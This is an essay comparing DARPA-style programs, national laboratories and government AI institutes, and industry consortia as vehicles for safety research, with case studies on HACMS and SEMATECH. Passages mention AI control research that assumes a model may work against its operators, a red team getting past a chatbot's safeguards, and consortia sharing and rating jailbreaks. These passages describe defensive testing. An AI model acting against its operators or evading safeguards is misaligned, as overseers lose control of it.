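The directors also ended projects, and all but three of those they terminated were rated red in their final quarter. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that staff adjusted timelines most often and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or money was cut produced less in the short term than others of similar final size. The staff may have correctly identified the weak projects, but cuts also disrupt teams, and it is hard to separate the two explanations.

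A program that gives its director so much power might suffer when the director leaves. About 70% of ARPA-E's projects changed director at least once, and the National Academies found no sign that this harmed them. Projects that changed director were somewhat more likely to file a patent application. These figures cover only the agency's first six years, and a battery project isn't much like a software project, but the figures suggest that short terms for directors do little harm.

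### HACMS: a drone and a helicopter

HACMS is the closest DARPA has come to a full test of the model on formal verification. Two earlier achievements persuaded the agency that it could work. Researchers in Australia had proved seL4 correct. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program can reach. Xavier Leroy in France had done the same for CompCert, a C compiler. Solvers, which automate parts of such proofs, had also improved. In one comparison on the same machine, the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds on a set of 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds.

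The managers chose vehicles in pairs. For aircraft, they chose a hobbyist's quadcopter with open-source software and the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Every researcher in the program could work on the quadcopter, but only Boeing's people had access to the helicopter. This let university researchers publish and share code without seeing military secrets. From the first year, the program was also designed to transfer the methods to engineers who hadn't invented them but had to make them work.

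According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a project page by the group behind seL4, the aircraft team had $18 million for four and a half years. Its members divided the work by layer:

- Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, and the University of Minnesota built tools that check a system's design before anyone writes the code.
- Galois, a software company, created Ivory, a language for writing flight software that compiles to memory-safe C.
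- The Australian group supplied seL4 and a smaller operating system for the flight controls.
- Boeing provided the helicopter and the engineers to rebuild its software.

The aircraft team spent about $4 million a year, a little over half what a middle-sized FRO spends. That figure excludes the years of earlier work on seL4, the hired attackers, and a separate team that applied similar methods to a ground robot and an army truck. The aircraft team's members needed each other's layers, so they didn't compete. The competitive pressure in HACMS came from the red team, professional hackers DARPA paid to break in.

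The red team first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control of the drone. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory errors involving components from other suppliers. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), says the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

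Sixteen months into the program, the aircraft team handed over a rebuilt quadcopter. The researchers had proved that its software was memory safe, would discard any message without valid credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message it received. The quadcopter still lacked some of the original's functions, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation. The red team had another six weeks and full access to the code but couldn't break in.

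In the second phase, the vehicles' mission computers, which handle communications and flight plans, ran seL4, with the critical software in one partition and the camera software in another. The managers made the test harder by giving the red team full administrator rights over the camera partition, as if it had already broken in. The red team could destroy the camera software, but in six weeks it failed to get out of the partition or disturb the flight. Boeing flew the helicopter with the new software 18 months ahead of schedule, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

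In the last test, in February 2017, the helicopter flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. Malicious code attacked its mission computer from the camera software and from an infected USB device. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls. The red team's final report found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components the team had assessed.

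HACMS therefore had an examiner who worked for the funder and gained nothing if the team passed. FROs tend to lack such an examiner. But DARPA ruled out radio jamming and attacks on the hardware, and the examiner had only six weeks, while a foreign intelligence service can spend years on a target.

### How much of the software the teams verified

DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, reports that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods". Not all of that code was proved correct. Formal methods range from quick automatic checks to complete proofs, and much of the new code received something in between. The programming language Ivory, for example, guarantees memory safety, as Rust does, but a program written in it may still do the wrong thing.

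The helicopter was more of a mixture:

| Part of the helicopter's software | What the team could guarantee |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, about 10,000 lines | A proof, checked by computer, that the code meets its specification |
| Geofence, which keeps the aircraft inside a set area | A proof that it works correctly |
| Communications, encryption and mission management | Memory safety from Ivory, without a full proof of correct behavior |
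| Flight computer's operating system | Nothing formal, as it was an ordinary commercial product |
| Camera software, running on Linux | Nothing, except that seL4 kept it away from everything else |

Klein and colleagues say that the field wasn't ready to verify all the software on such a vehicle. Most of the helicopter's security came from the small verified core, which confined the unverified parts. Boeing first ran the whole mission computer, unchanged, inside a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let the engineers divide the software into compartments and rewrite the critical ones.

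The approach would suit other old systems because it doesn't require replacing all the code, but it only works if engineers can isolate the dangerous parts. If safety depends on the detailed behavior of one very large component, isolation doesn't help much, and Klein and colleagues expect diminishing returns.

Boeing's engineers made all the changes to the helicopter, with some support from the researchers, according to Cofer and colleagues. Klein and colleagues say the engineers did most of the work. Some came from Boeing's defense business rather than its research division, which matters because people like them would have to use the methods after the program ended.

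### What happened after HACMS

Critics usually object that DARPA-style programs end on schedule and leave prototypes that nobody owns. HACMS should have been well protected against this because it had an industrial partner from the start, a dramatic demonstration, and a final phase in which researchers worked with the managers of other military systems, including small robots, ship controls, networked weapons and satellites.

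Much of that final phase produced reports on which HACMS tools might help, and only some of the studies reached a working demonstration. DARPA says it has since applied the tools successfully to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and that parts of government and industry have adopted them. But this is one of the agency's favorite programs, and it doesn't say how many systems in service use the tools.

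Fisher, Launchbury and Richards wanted military agencies to require proofs of correctness when they buy software, so that contractors would have to learn the methods and could then use them in products such as pacemakers. Congress responded with a clause in a defense act, as Fisher notes in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, but the clause only told the Department of Defense to study tools like those from HACMS, and a study doesn't require contractors to hire anyone.

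DARPA's own *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, written at least seven years after the program ended, acknowledges that until recently formal verification was too complex for defense companies to adopt widely. The tools are still less polished than ordinary programming tools, and some need expertise that few engineers have. Fisher and colleagues listed the shortage of experts as an obstacle in 2017.

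The objection is largely right about HACMS as a single program. The program produced convincing evidence and working tools, but no organization was responsible for making those tools easy to use, training engineers, or persuading the people who write military contracts. The teams released most of their software as open source, which lets others use it but doesn't fund its maintenance. The seL4 kernel was in a better position because it already had its own research group before DARPA became involved.

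The objection is weaker against DARPA as an agency, because it can fund the next step when a program ends. It followed HACMS with more programs, including CASE, which the seL4 group joined; SafeDocs, on the software that reads incoming files; and PROVERS, which is building tools to help ordinary engineers with verification. The National Academies describe this as normal for DARPA, whose offices may support a line of technology for decades. A philanthropist who copies the form for one five-year program in AI safety would have no later programs to continue the work, and should probably set aside money for whoever takes over the results.

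### TRACTOR and programs on AI safety

DARPA launched TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust") in 2024. The program aims to build software that translates old C code largely by itself into Rust as good as an experienced programmer would write, according to heise's *DARPA declares war on memory errors*. The first program manager, Dan Wallach, wanted teams to combine language models with older techniques that analyze code both without running it and as it runs. He planned to test their tools in public competitions. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge also used a public contest, for AI systems that find and repair software flaws.

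At TRACTOR's launch, Wallach said that chatbots could already translate short pieces of C, often but not always very well. The Bun rewrite suggests that commercial models may now do much of the translation that TRACTOR set out to make possible. TRACTOR's most useful product could be its public tests, because people choosing a translation tool need to know how often each one changes what a program does.

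Fisher and colleagues, writing about HACMS, advise against verifying existing code because it is far easier to write a program and its proof together than to add a proof years later. Rewriting an old library in Rust produces new code, so engineers could write the proof alongside it. They would still have to work out what the old code was supposed to do, which is often the hard part.

TRACTOR can't make a volunteer maintainer accept the translated code. Bradley and Sastry considered a DARPA project for the Great Refactor but preferred an FRO. The history of HACMS supports their view on adoption, though not on inventing the tools. An FRO could take the best translator from a DARPA program and spend its own budget on testing and on maintainers.

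The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), control (limiting the harm a misbehaving model can do) and robustness against attack. Britain's ARIA had already used the same form for its Safeguarded AI program. The HACMS exam would transfer well to control. It gave hackers administrator rights over the camera partition, and AI control research similarly assumes that the model may be working against its operators and that the rest of the system must stay secure anyway. A manager could give a red team full knowledge of the defenses and six weeks to get a model past them. Robustness could be tested in a similar way. Interpretability is harder to test because researchers often have no independent way to check whether an explanation of a model's behavior is correct. A manager would first have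 to pay someone to build models whose inner workings are known in advance.

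## The case for national laboratories and government institutes

A national laboratory keeps its own engineers, guards and computers for decades, while a DARPA program pays outside teams for a few years. The US Energy Department has 17 of these laboratories. Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, has more than 10,000 employees and spends more in a year than donors have given to all of Convergent Research's focused research organizations (FROs).

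Some governments have also set up small institutes to test AI models. Their technical staff work directly for a government department and mostly examine systems that companies have built.

### Who runs a national laboratory

At 16 of the 17 laboratories, a contractor manages the site and employs the staff. The government generally owns the buildings and equipment, but not always the land. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, stands on University of California land. The contractor can be a university, a company or a partnership. Its contract usually runs for about five years at first, and the department can extend it for much longer if the laboratory performs well. If the department changes contractors, as it did at Los Alamos in 2018, most of the scientists stay and get a new employer.

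A laboratory has one main sponsoring agency, but others can pay for work too. Military and intelligence agencies buy research from the Energy Department's laboratories. Having several sponsors protects a laboratory when one of them loses interest, though it can also pull the laboratory away from its original purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* lists this drift among complaints about such centers. It also cites a panel of experts who thought that the best sponsors set the objectives and let the laboratory choose the projects. The Energy Department has not always done so, and critics complained of micromanagement after it tightened its oversight.

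The federation wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new AI laboratory of this type, run by a contractor, to evaluate models and study their security. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full version, it cites the Software Engineering Institute, a contractor-run center with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million a year. That is about $186,000 per person, roughly half of what a middle-sized FRO can spend per person. A contractor can pay more than the civil service, but a laboratory on that budget would still struggle to hire many AI specialists.

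### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | £60 million a year until 2029/30 | $10 million a year |
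| Extra money | £120 million, announced in October 2026 | A $10 million loan, spread over two years |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Probably around 30 |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

The British budget and staff numbers come from DSIT, and the extra £120 million from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American center's budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts the loan, and so finds a ratio of almost six to one. The estimate of 30 is based on its report that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The Great Refactor alone would cost nearly twice CAISSI's regular budget each year.

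The British institute has used its money to become a useful outside tester. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, and it leads the Alignment Project, which funds outside research. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the US to get access for safety testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and that its red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But the institute can't force a company to fix anything, and companies don't tell it how they train their leading models.

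### A cluster that can resist state attackers

National laboratories have their strongest claim to the secure computing cluster. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
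| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

An SL5 attacker can spend a hundred times as much as an SL4 attacker. It can bribe or threaten employees, tamper with equipment before delivery, and use software flaws that nobody else has found. Ordinary company security can't deal with all of this. RAND judged in 2024 that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

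RAND's measures for SL5 include isolated networks for training and research, hardware that lets people use a model without reading its weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. For example, if a model's weights take up one terabyte and the only cable out of the building carries 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder who had taken over every computer inside would need almost four months of continuous transmission to copy the weights. The same cable could carry dozens of pages of text a second, which is enough for a small group of users but far too little for a popular commercial service.

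People outside government have done much of the public design work. The SL5 Task Force has drafted a standard, RAND has described a facility for running finished models, and IFP has called for funding. None of them has the armed guards or counterintelligence service that the weapons laboratories have. The laboratories also have staff with security clearances and networks that already carry nuclear weapons designs. Their staff could learn how foreign agencies have broken into similar systems from classified reports that a private operator might not be allowed to see.

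Permanence also matters because a secure cluster needs work for as long as it operates. Attackers find new methods, chips go out of date, and somebody has to screen each new employee. An FRO with five years of funding could design the cluster or test parts of it, but would be a poor choice to guard it for 20 years.

However, a good perimeter doesn't stop a trusted insider. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb while he was working on it. A training cluster would be especially exposed to this risk because hundreds of researchers might need to change its software.

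Their very large computers are a weaker argument for the national laboratories than they used to be. El Capitan, the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses for nuclear weapons work, has about 44,000 main processors, while AI companies were already building clusters of 100,000 chips in 2024. The laboratories know how to operate such machines securely, but they don't have a spare one for training a frontier model. IFP estimates that a full-scale secure data center would cost tens of billions of dollars, several times what Los Alamos spends in a year.

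It looks more realistic for a company to pay for the chips and the government to provide and protect the site. The Energy Department took a step toward this in July 2025, when it chose four of its sites for private companies to build AI data centers and power plants. But building on federal land doesn't by itself bring a data center to SL5. The company and the department would also need to agree on who screens staff, who inspects the hardware, and who can shut the system down after a suspected breach. They would need to agree before construction, because one-way data links and separate compartments are hard to add to a finished building.

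### What the laboratories now do on AI

The laboratories' largest AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed agreements to take part. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to NIST, which joined in August 2026. Most of the mission therefore involves using AI and has little to do with making AI safe.

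NIST's own contribution includes a two-year project closer to security engineering, which aims to speed up the development of AI agents that find and remedy cyberattacks on power grids, water plants, hospitals and banks. A second two-year project aims to increase drone production tenfold. Both run through a partnership with MITRE, a nonprofit that operates research centers for the government, so neither would test how well the Energy Department's laboratories manage such work.

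The case for the laboratories is better when it rests on their work with dangerous knowledge. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, on software that flags worrying conversations about such weapons. The agency's experts knew which details were dangerous and could give the company a list of warning signs that was safe to share. In early trials, the software sorted 96% of test conversations correctly. A company or university could have written the software, but it would have had trouble finding out what to look for.

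In 2025 OpenAI also agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for use by scientists at three weapons laboratories. This is a small precedent for a shared secure cluster, because it involved putting a company's valuable weights on a government machine. The agreement covered running a finished model but not training a new one.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and coordinates with the Energy Department, the military and the intelligence agencies. NIST reports that the center's 2026 work includes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and an agreement to support AI evaluation at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other federal agencies. A small civilian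 office can do this work well, and it can talk to companies and academics more freely than a weapons laboratory.

### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Some people want governments to build a much larger institution, a "CERN for AI". CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets more than 20 member states share machines that none of them would build alone. A CERN for AI would let countries share computing and researchers in the same way, but its supporters want it for different reasons.

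Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), consider an international "AI Safety Project" that would give safety researchers large amounts of computing and access to advanced models. They argue that companies and countries will underfund safety research because it is a public good. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European-led laboratory for trustworthy AI costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. The think tank is at least as concerned with Europe's competitiveness as with safety. Samuel Hammond, an American policy analyst, called in 2023 for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", with government-owned data centers, an ambitious research program, and a place where rival companies could share their plans in confidence. He hoped this would slow the race between them.

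Ho and colleagues point out two difficulties with their proposal for a separate safety project. It could draw researchers away from the companies where their work would have the most effect, and companies might refuse to share models with it for security reasons. The security problem gets worse as more countries join. CERN publishes its results and doesn't need to hide its machines from members, whereas an SL5 cluster has to keep its weights secret from very capable intelligence services, some of which may belong to member states or have agents in them. A large international laboratory would be better suited to open research on smaller models than to guarding the most dangerous ones.

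Speed is another problem. The American federation found that recent contractor-run centers took about 18 months to set up, and those involved only one government. A treaty between 20 governments would probably take longer, because they would have to agree on a site, voting rules and each member's share of the cost.

### The December 2026 dispute over cryptography

Supporters of government laboratories say some research is too sensitive to leave to private organizations. A dispute over AI and encryption tested this argument in late 2026. It involved the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones.

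During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISSI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). Some officials feared that China would steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. Anthropic has held back since October and Google since November, and OpenAI has also paused, according to anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and whether to require that it see any significant finding first.

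Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) replied publicly on December 5. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's newer standards, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

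Everyone involved accepted that the findings needed protection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, agreed that researchers should disclose dangerous weaknesses carefully and give defenders time to respond. But she opposes slowing discovery, because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but other experts who doubt the NSA's plan make the same point.

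Secrecy offers less protection in cryptography than it does for the secure cluster. If guards keep a foreign agency from copying a model's weights, the agency has to train its own model, which may cost billions of dollars. But a foreign team with a good enough model can independently find a mathematical weakness, even if the NSA keeps it secret. One of Geo News's sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause could use up most of the time that defenders have to find the remaining weaknesses first.

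The dispute is therefore a stronger argument for government handling of dangerous results than for moving the research into government. It also shows a drawback of requiring clearances, since the many foreign experts at American AI companies might lose access to their own work. A national laboratory with cleared staff could let the research continue securely, which would be better than stopping it. But the companies made these discoveries with unreleased models, which a laboratory would first have to obtain.

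Trust is also a concern, because the NSA could use a newly discovered weakness to spy on others before warning the public. This gives it a reason to want the first look and to delay publication. In this case it did warn the public, and sooner than the companies expected. A civilian laboratory or institute with a duty to tell defenders would have less of a conflict of interest, but it would need enough experts. VandeHei thinks only the NSA has the skills and staff to test the top models. But Transformer describes CAISSI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, so it may mainly be short of staff and money.

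### Pay, hiring and changing mandates

Government pay is a serious problem for the institutes. The British institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The Star. That is slightly less than IFP would pay a Rust engineer and about half what it would pay many AI engineers. In the US, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times that limit, according to the American federation.

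Avoiding conflicts of interest can add to the financial sacrifice of joining a government institute. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold an early stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked like it might reach $900 billion. The institute has still been able to recruit, partly because some people see the work as a limited period of public service. But such people leave after a few years, and some of the institute's researchers have gone to Resolution. This turnover is more of a problem for a cluster whose operators need years of experience with one system than for a series of model tests.

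Political interference has damaged the American center more than low pay has. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, then gave it its current name in 2026. A bill that a House committee approved in June would have named it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The British institute also changed its name in 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and kept growing, so a new name isn't necessarily harmful.

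The changes in leadership and independence were worse. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reports. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about this. By November, the center still had no permanent director, and the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this arrangement will bring the center more influence and money, but it also makes it easier for officials to suppress unwelcome findings.

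Congress could make the center more stable. The House bill would establish it in law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, considered that too little and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew that amendment and a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. If the bill passes, it would probably do more to keep the center open than to protect its freedom to publish.

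A contractor-run laboratory has more protection, since the contractor employs the scientists and its contract can outlast a president's term. Having several sponsors can also keep work going after one changes its priorities. But all these institutions depend on Congress for money, and a sponsor can forbid the release of classified results. VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Public accountability, a supposed advantage of government institutions, is much weaker when voters and most members of Congress don't know what an institution has decided.

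### How well the results reach users

The British institute's results reach AI companies quickly. Its red team reports flaws to a company, which tries to fix them and reports back. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on recent models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the institute and none discovered by the American center. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which DSIT calls an international reference point. However, the institute deals mostly with a handful of companies that already want to fix their models, whereas the Great Refactor would have to win over many maintainers.

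National laboratories have a mixed record of serving users. *Reinventing Public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001) found that the Energy Department's laboratories patented much more after reforms in the 1980s made technology transfer easier, with no obvious fall in patent quality. But patents and licenses are a poor measure for free software. The department's Exascale Computing Project spent about $1.8 billion on software and applications for a new generation of supercomputers. When it ended in 2024, the department had to fund new organizations to maintain the software, even though the laboratories were permanent. Australia's national science agency closed the group behind seL4. A permanent institution can still drop a tool, so a funder should ask for a separate commitment to maintain it.

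Secrecy makes transition harder still. If a laboratory builds an SL5 cluster on a classified site, the companies that most need to copy the design may not be able to see it. HACMS dealt with a similar problem by giving every researcher an open quadcopter and keeping the military helicopter for Boeing's staff. A laboratory could likewise build a small unclassified cluster with the same one-way links and compartments, and let companies and outside red teams examine it while the classified cluster stays closed.

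## The case for industry consortia

A consortium lets companies share the cost of work that each would otherwise do alone. For example, six AI developers that want to know whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus can fund one shared test instead of building six whose results can't be compared. Because the members direct the work, the people who will use the results help choose what gets built, which should make the results easier to adopt. Consortia are also well suited to setting standards, which have little value until most of an industry follows them, and to sharing warnings, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's.

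### Why members hold back

Suppose a $10 million tool would be worth $3 million to each of ten companies. None of them would build it alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays $1 million and gains $2 million overall. But if the tool will be free to everyone, a company that expects the other nine to pay does better by staying out. And if members choose their own contributions, each company gets back only about 30 cents of value for every dollar it contributes.

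Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* reviews economic models of this free riding, in which companies can research separately or through a joint venture, and can set their budgets separately or together. In these models, a joint venture produces the most useful research of any arrangement if its members commit to a common budget, and the least if each member decides for itself what to pay. A consortium that wants to do expensive work should therefore fix its members' dues in advance. It could also keep its results for members, but that would defeat the purpose of a safety tool meant as a public good.

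A company can pay its dues and still keep its best engineers and ideas for itself. Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices or limit output together, gives companies another reason for caution. Congress gave registered research consortia a partial exemption in 1984, but AI companies could probably defend a shared test more easily than an agreement to delay a product. A board of competitors also tends to choose goals that hurt none of them, even though the most useful safety work may well embarrass one of the members.

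### SEMATECH

American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese rivals in the 1980s, and in 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that this could threaten national security. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology) over 1987 and 1988. The Defense Department agreed to pay half of a budget of about $200 million a year. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, members had to provide at least the other half. Only American companies could join, and SEMATECH turned away Japan's NEC even though NEC had a US plant.

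SEMATECH's founders first planned to make chips together. *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) describes the original mission as running a pilot factory where members could improve their manufacturing processes. They planned to match Japan in the second of three phases and retake the lead in the third. But chipmakers competed partly through their manufacturing methods, so each had reason to keep its best ones out of a shared factory.

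In 1989 SEMATECH settled on improving manufacturing equipment and materials instead, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. This suited cooperation much better because chipmakers bought their machines from outside suppliers. A better machine could help all of them without revealing anyone's methods, and they could still compete on chip design. The suppliers gained too, and their association had a seat on SEMATECH's board.

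SEMATECH's progress was uneven. In *A Report to Congress*, the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH credited the consortium with substantially improving relations between chipmakers and suppliers during 1989. GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) found that two projects with major suppliers were behind schedule. In July 1992, GAO expected SEMATECH to meet its goal of making state-of-the-art chips with only American equipment, but thought this would bring the American industry level with Japan rather than ahead of it (*SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program*).

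Some members were losing patience by then, and three left in 1992. Tech Monitor reported that only half of the members said they were breaking even or seeing a return. IBM didn't expect to recoup its $100 million until 1996. DARPA thought the industry should start paying for the research itself, and planned to divide $80 million a year among SEMATECH, individual companies and universities.

Federal funding ended in fiscal 1996 by mutual agreement, and the companies then paid more than they had while the government was contributing. Flamm and Wang consider this the only certain evidence of SEMATECH's value, since companies rarely keep paying for something useless. These payments don't show that the public got a good return on its half, or that the companies would have started without federal money. SEMATECH also stopped excluding foreign companies. It began working with them in 1995 on equipment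 for larger silicon wafers, and became International SEMATECH in 1999.

### What economists could measure

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. Members should have spent more on research in total if SEMATECH committed them to research that also helped their rivals, and less if it mainly let them share work they had been duplicating. The paper compared members' research spending as a share of sales with that of other American semiconductor companies from 1971 to 1993, controlling for lasting differences between companies, industry-wide changes in each year, and each company's spending the year before.

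In the estimate that gives larger companies more weight, membership reduced a company's annual research spending by an amount equal to about 1.5% of its sales. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members were sharing work, and argued that this alone doesn't justify a government subsidy.

Flamm and Wang reran Irwin and Klenow's analysis and found serious problems. They got the same weighted estimate, but their unweighted estimate was almost zero, whereas Irwin and Klenow had published a fall of about 1% of sales. Of the 71 companies in the sample, only six belonged to SEMATECH, and 12 weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates remained imprecise. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

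Companies can spend less on research without learning less. If 14 companies had each been running the same experiment and now share the results of one, they spend a fourteenth as much and know just as much as before. Sharing can also lead to new research. Flamm and Wang give the example of two companies that must finish the same three preliminary projects before each can start its own. Splitting the cost of the preliminary projects may make both companies' own projects worth doing.

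Link, Teece and Finan instead calculated the rate of return that members earned on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. This is closer to what a company would want to know when deciding whether to join. But their study didn't estimate the benefit to the public, and its sample of completed projects excluded members' losses on abandoned ones.

The economist John Horrigan studied how share prices reacted when SEMATECH announced technical results. According to Flamm and Wang's account of the study, members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained considerably, while those that only made chips, such as Intel, gained little. Some companies outside SEMATECH also seemed to benefit, so even a closed consortium may have free riders.

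None of these studies shows that SEMATECH rescued the American chip industry. The industry had stopped losing market share by 1992, but GAO said it was unclear how much credit SEMATECH deserved. Other things had changed too, including a 1986 trade agreement with Japan and Intel's success with microprocessors. In *Federal Research* (1992), GAO judged that such an alliance can help an industry's technology but was unsure whether anyone could repeat that result elsewhere.

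### AI consortia and what they have built

The budgets and products of AI consortia are better evidence of what they can do than their impressive membership lists. The table covers an association of leading AI companies, a government-run consortium, and an engineering group that publishes benchmarks. The first budget comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), and the last from tax filings in ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association*.

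| Consortium | Money | Staff | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | $3 million revenue in fiscal 2025 | No number in its annual report | Guidance, a system for sharing threats, a scale for rating jailbreaks |
| NIST AI Consortium | No budget in NIST's announcement or FAQs | No number given; NIST staff and members' employees | Draft standards and evaluation methods, still in preparation |
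| MLCommons | $8.2 million spent in 2024, not all on safety | No salaries in its tax filings | AILuminate, a set of safety tests |

**The Frontier Model Forum.** Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI pay for the Forum through fees and supply its board members, most of whom work on policy or public affairs. The Forum's revenue would employ eight people at $350,000 per person-year, the cost at a typical focused research organization (FRO). SEMATECH's budget was more than 60 times that revenue, even before adjusting for inflation. The Forum therefore mostly writes about engineering instead of doing it, and publishes guides to subjects such as testing models for biological risks.

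The Forum's most practical work is a system for exchanging sensitive information. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, members can tell each other about flaws in their models, attempts to break in, and dangerous new capabilities, and may use what they learn only for safety and security. By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. Setting up the system took legal as well as technical work, because the Forum had to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

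In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no example that an outsider could check. It also argues that companies will share less if sharing obliges them to report an incident to regulators. This is plausible, but convenient for the companies that fund the Forum.

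The Forum has also released the first version of a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers, and is taking public comments on it until December 21, 2026. An assessor scores how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A common scale would help companies fix the worst problems first. The Forum acknowledges in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* that it still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

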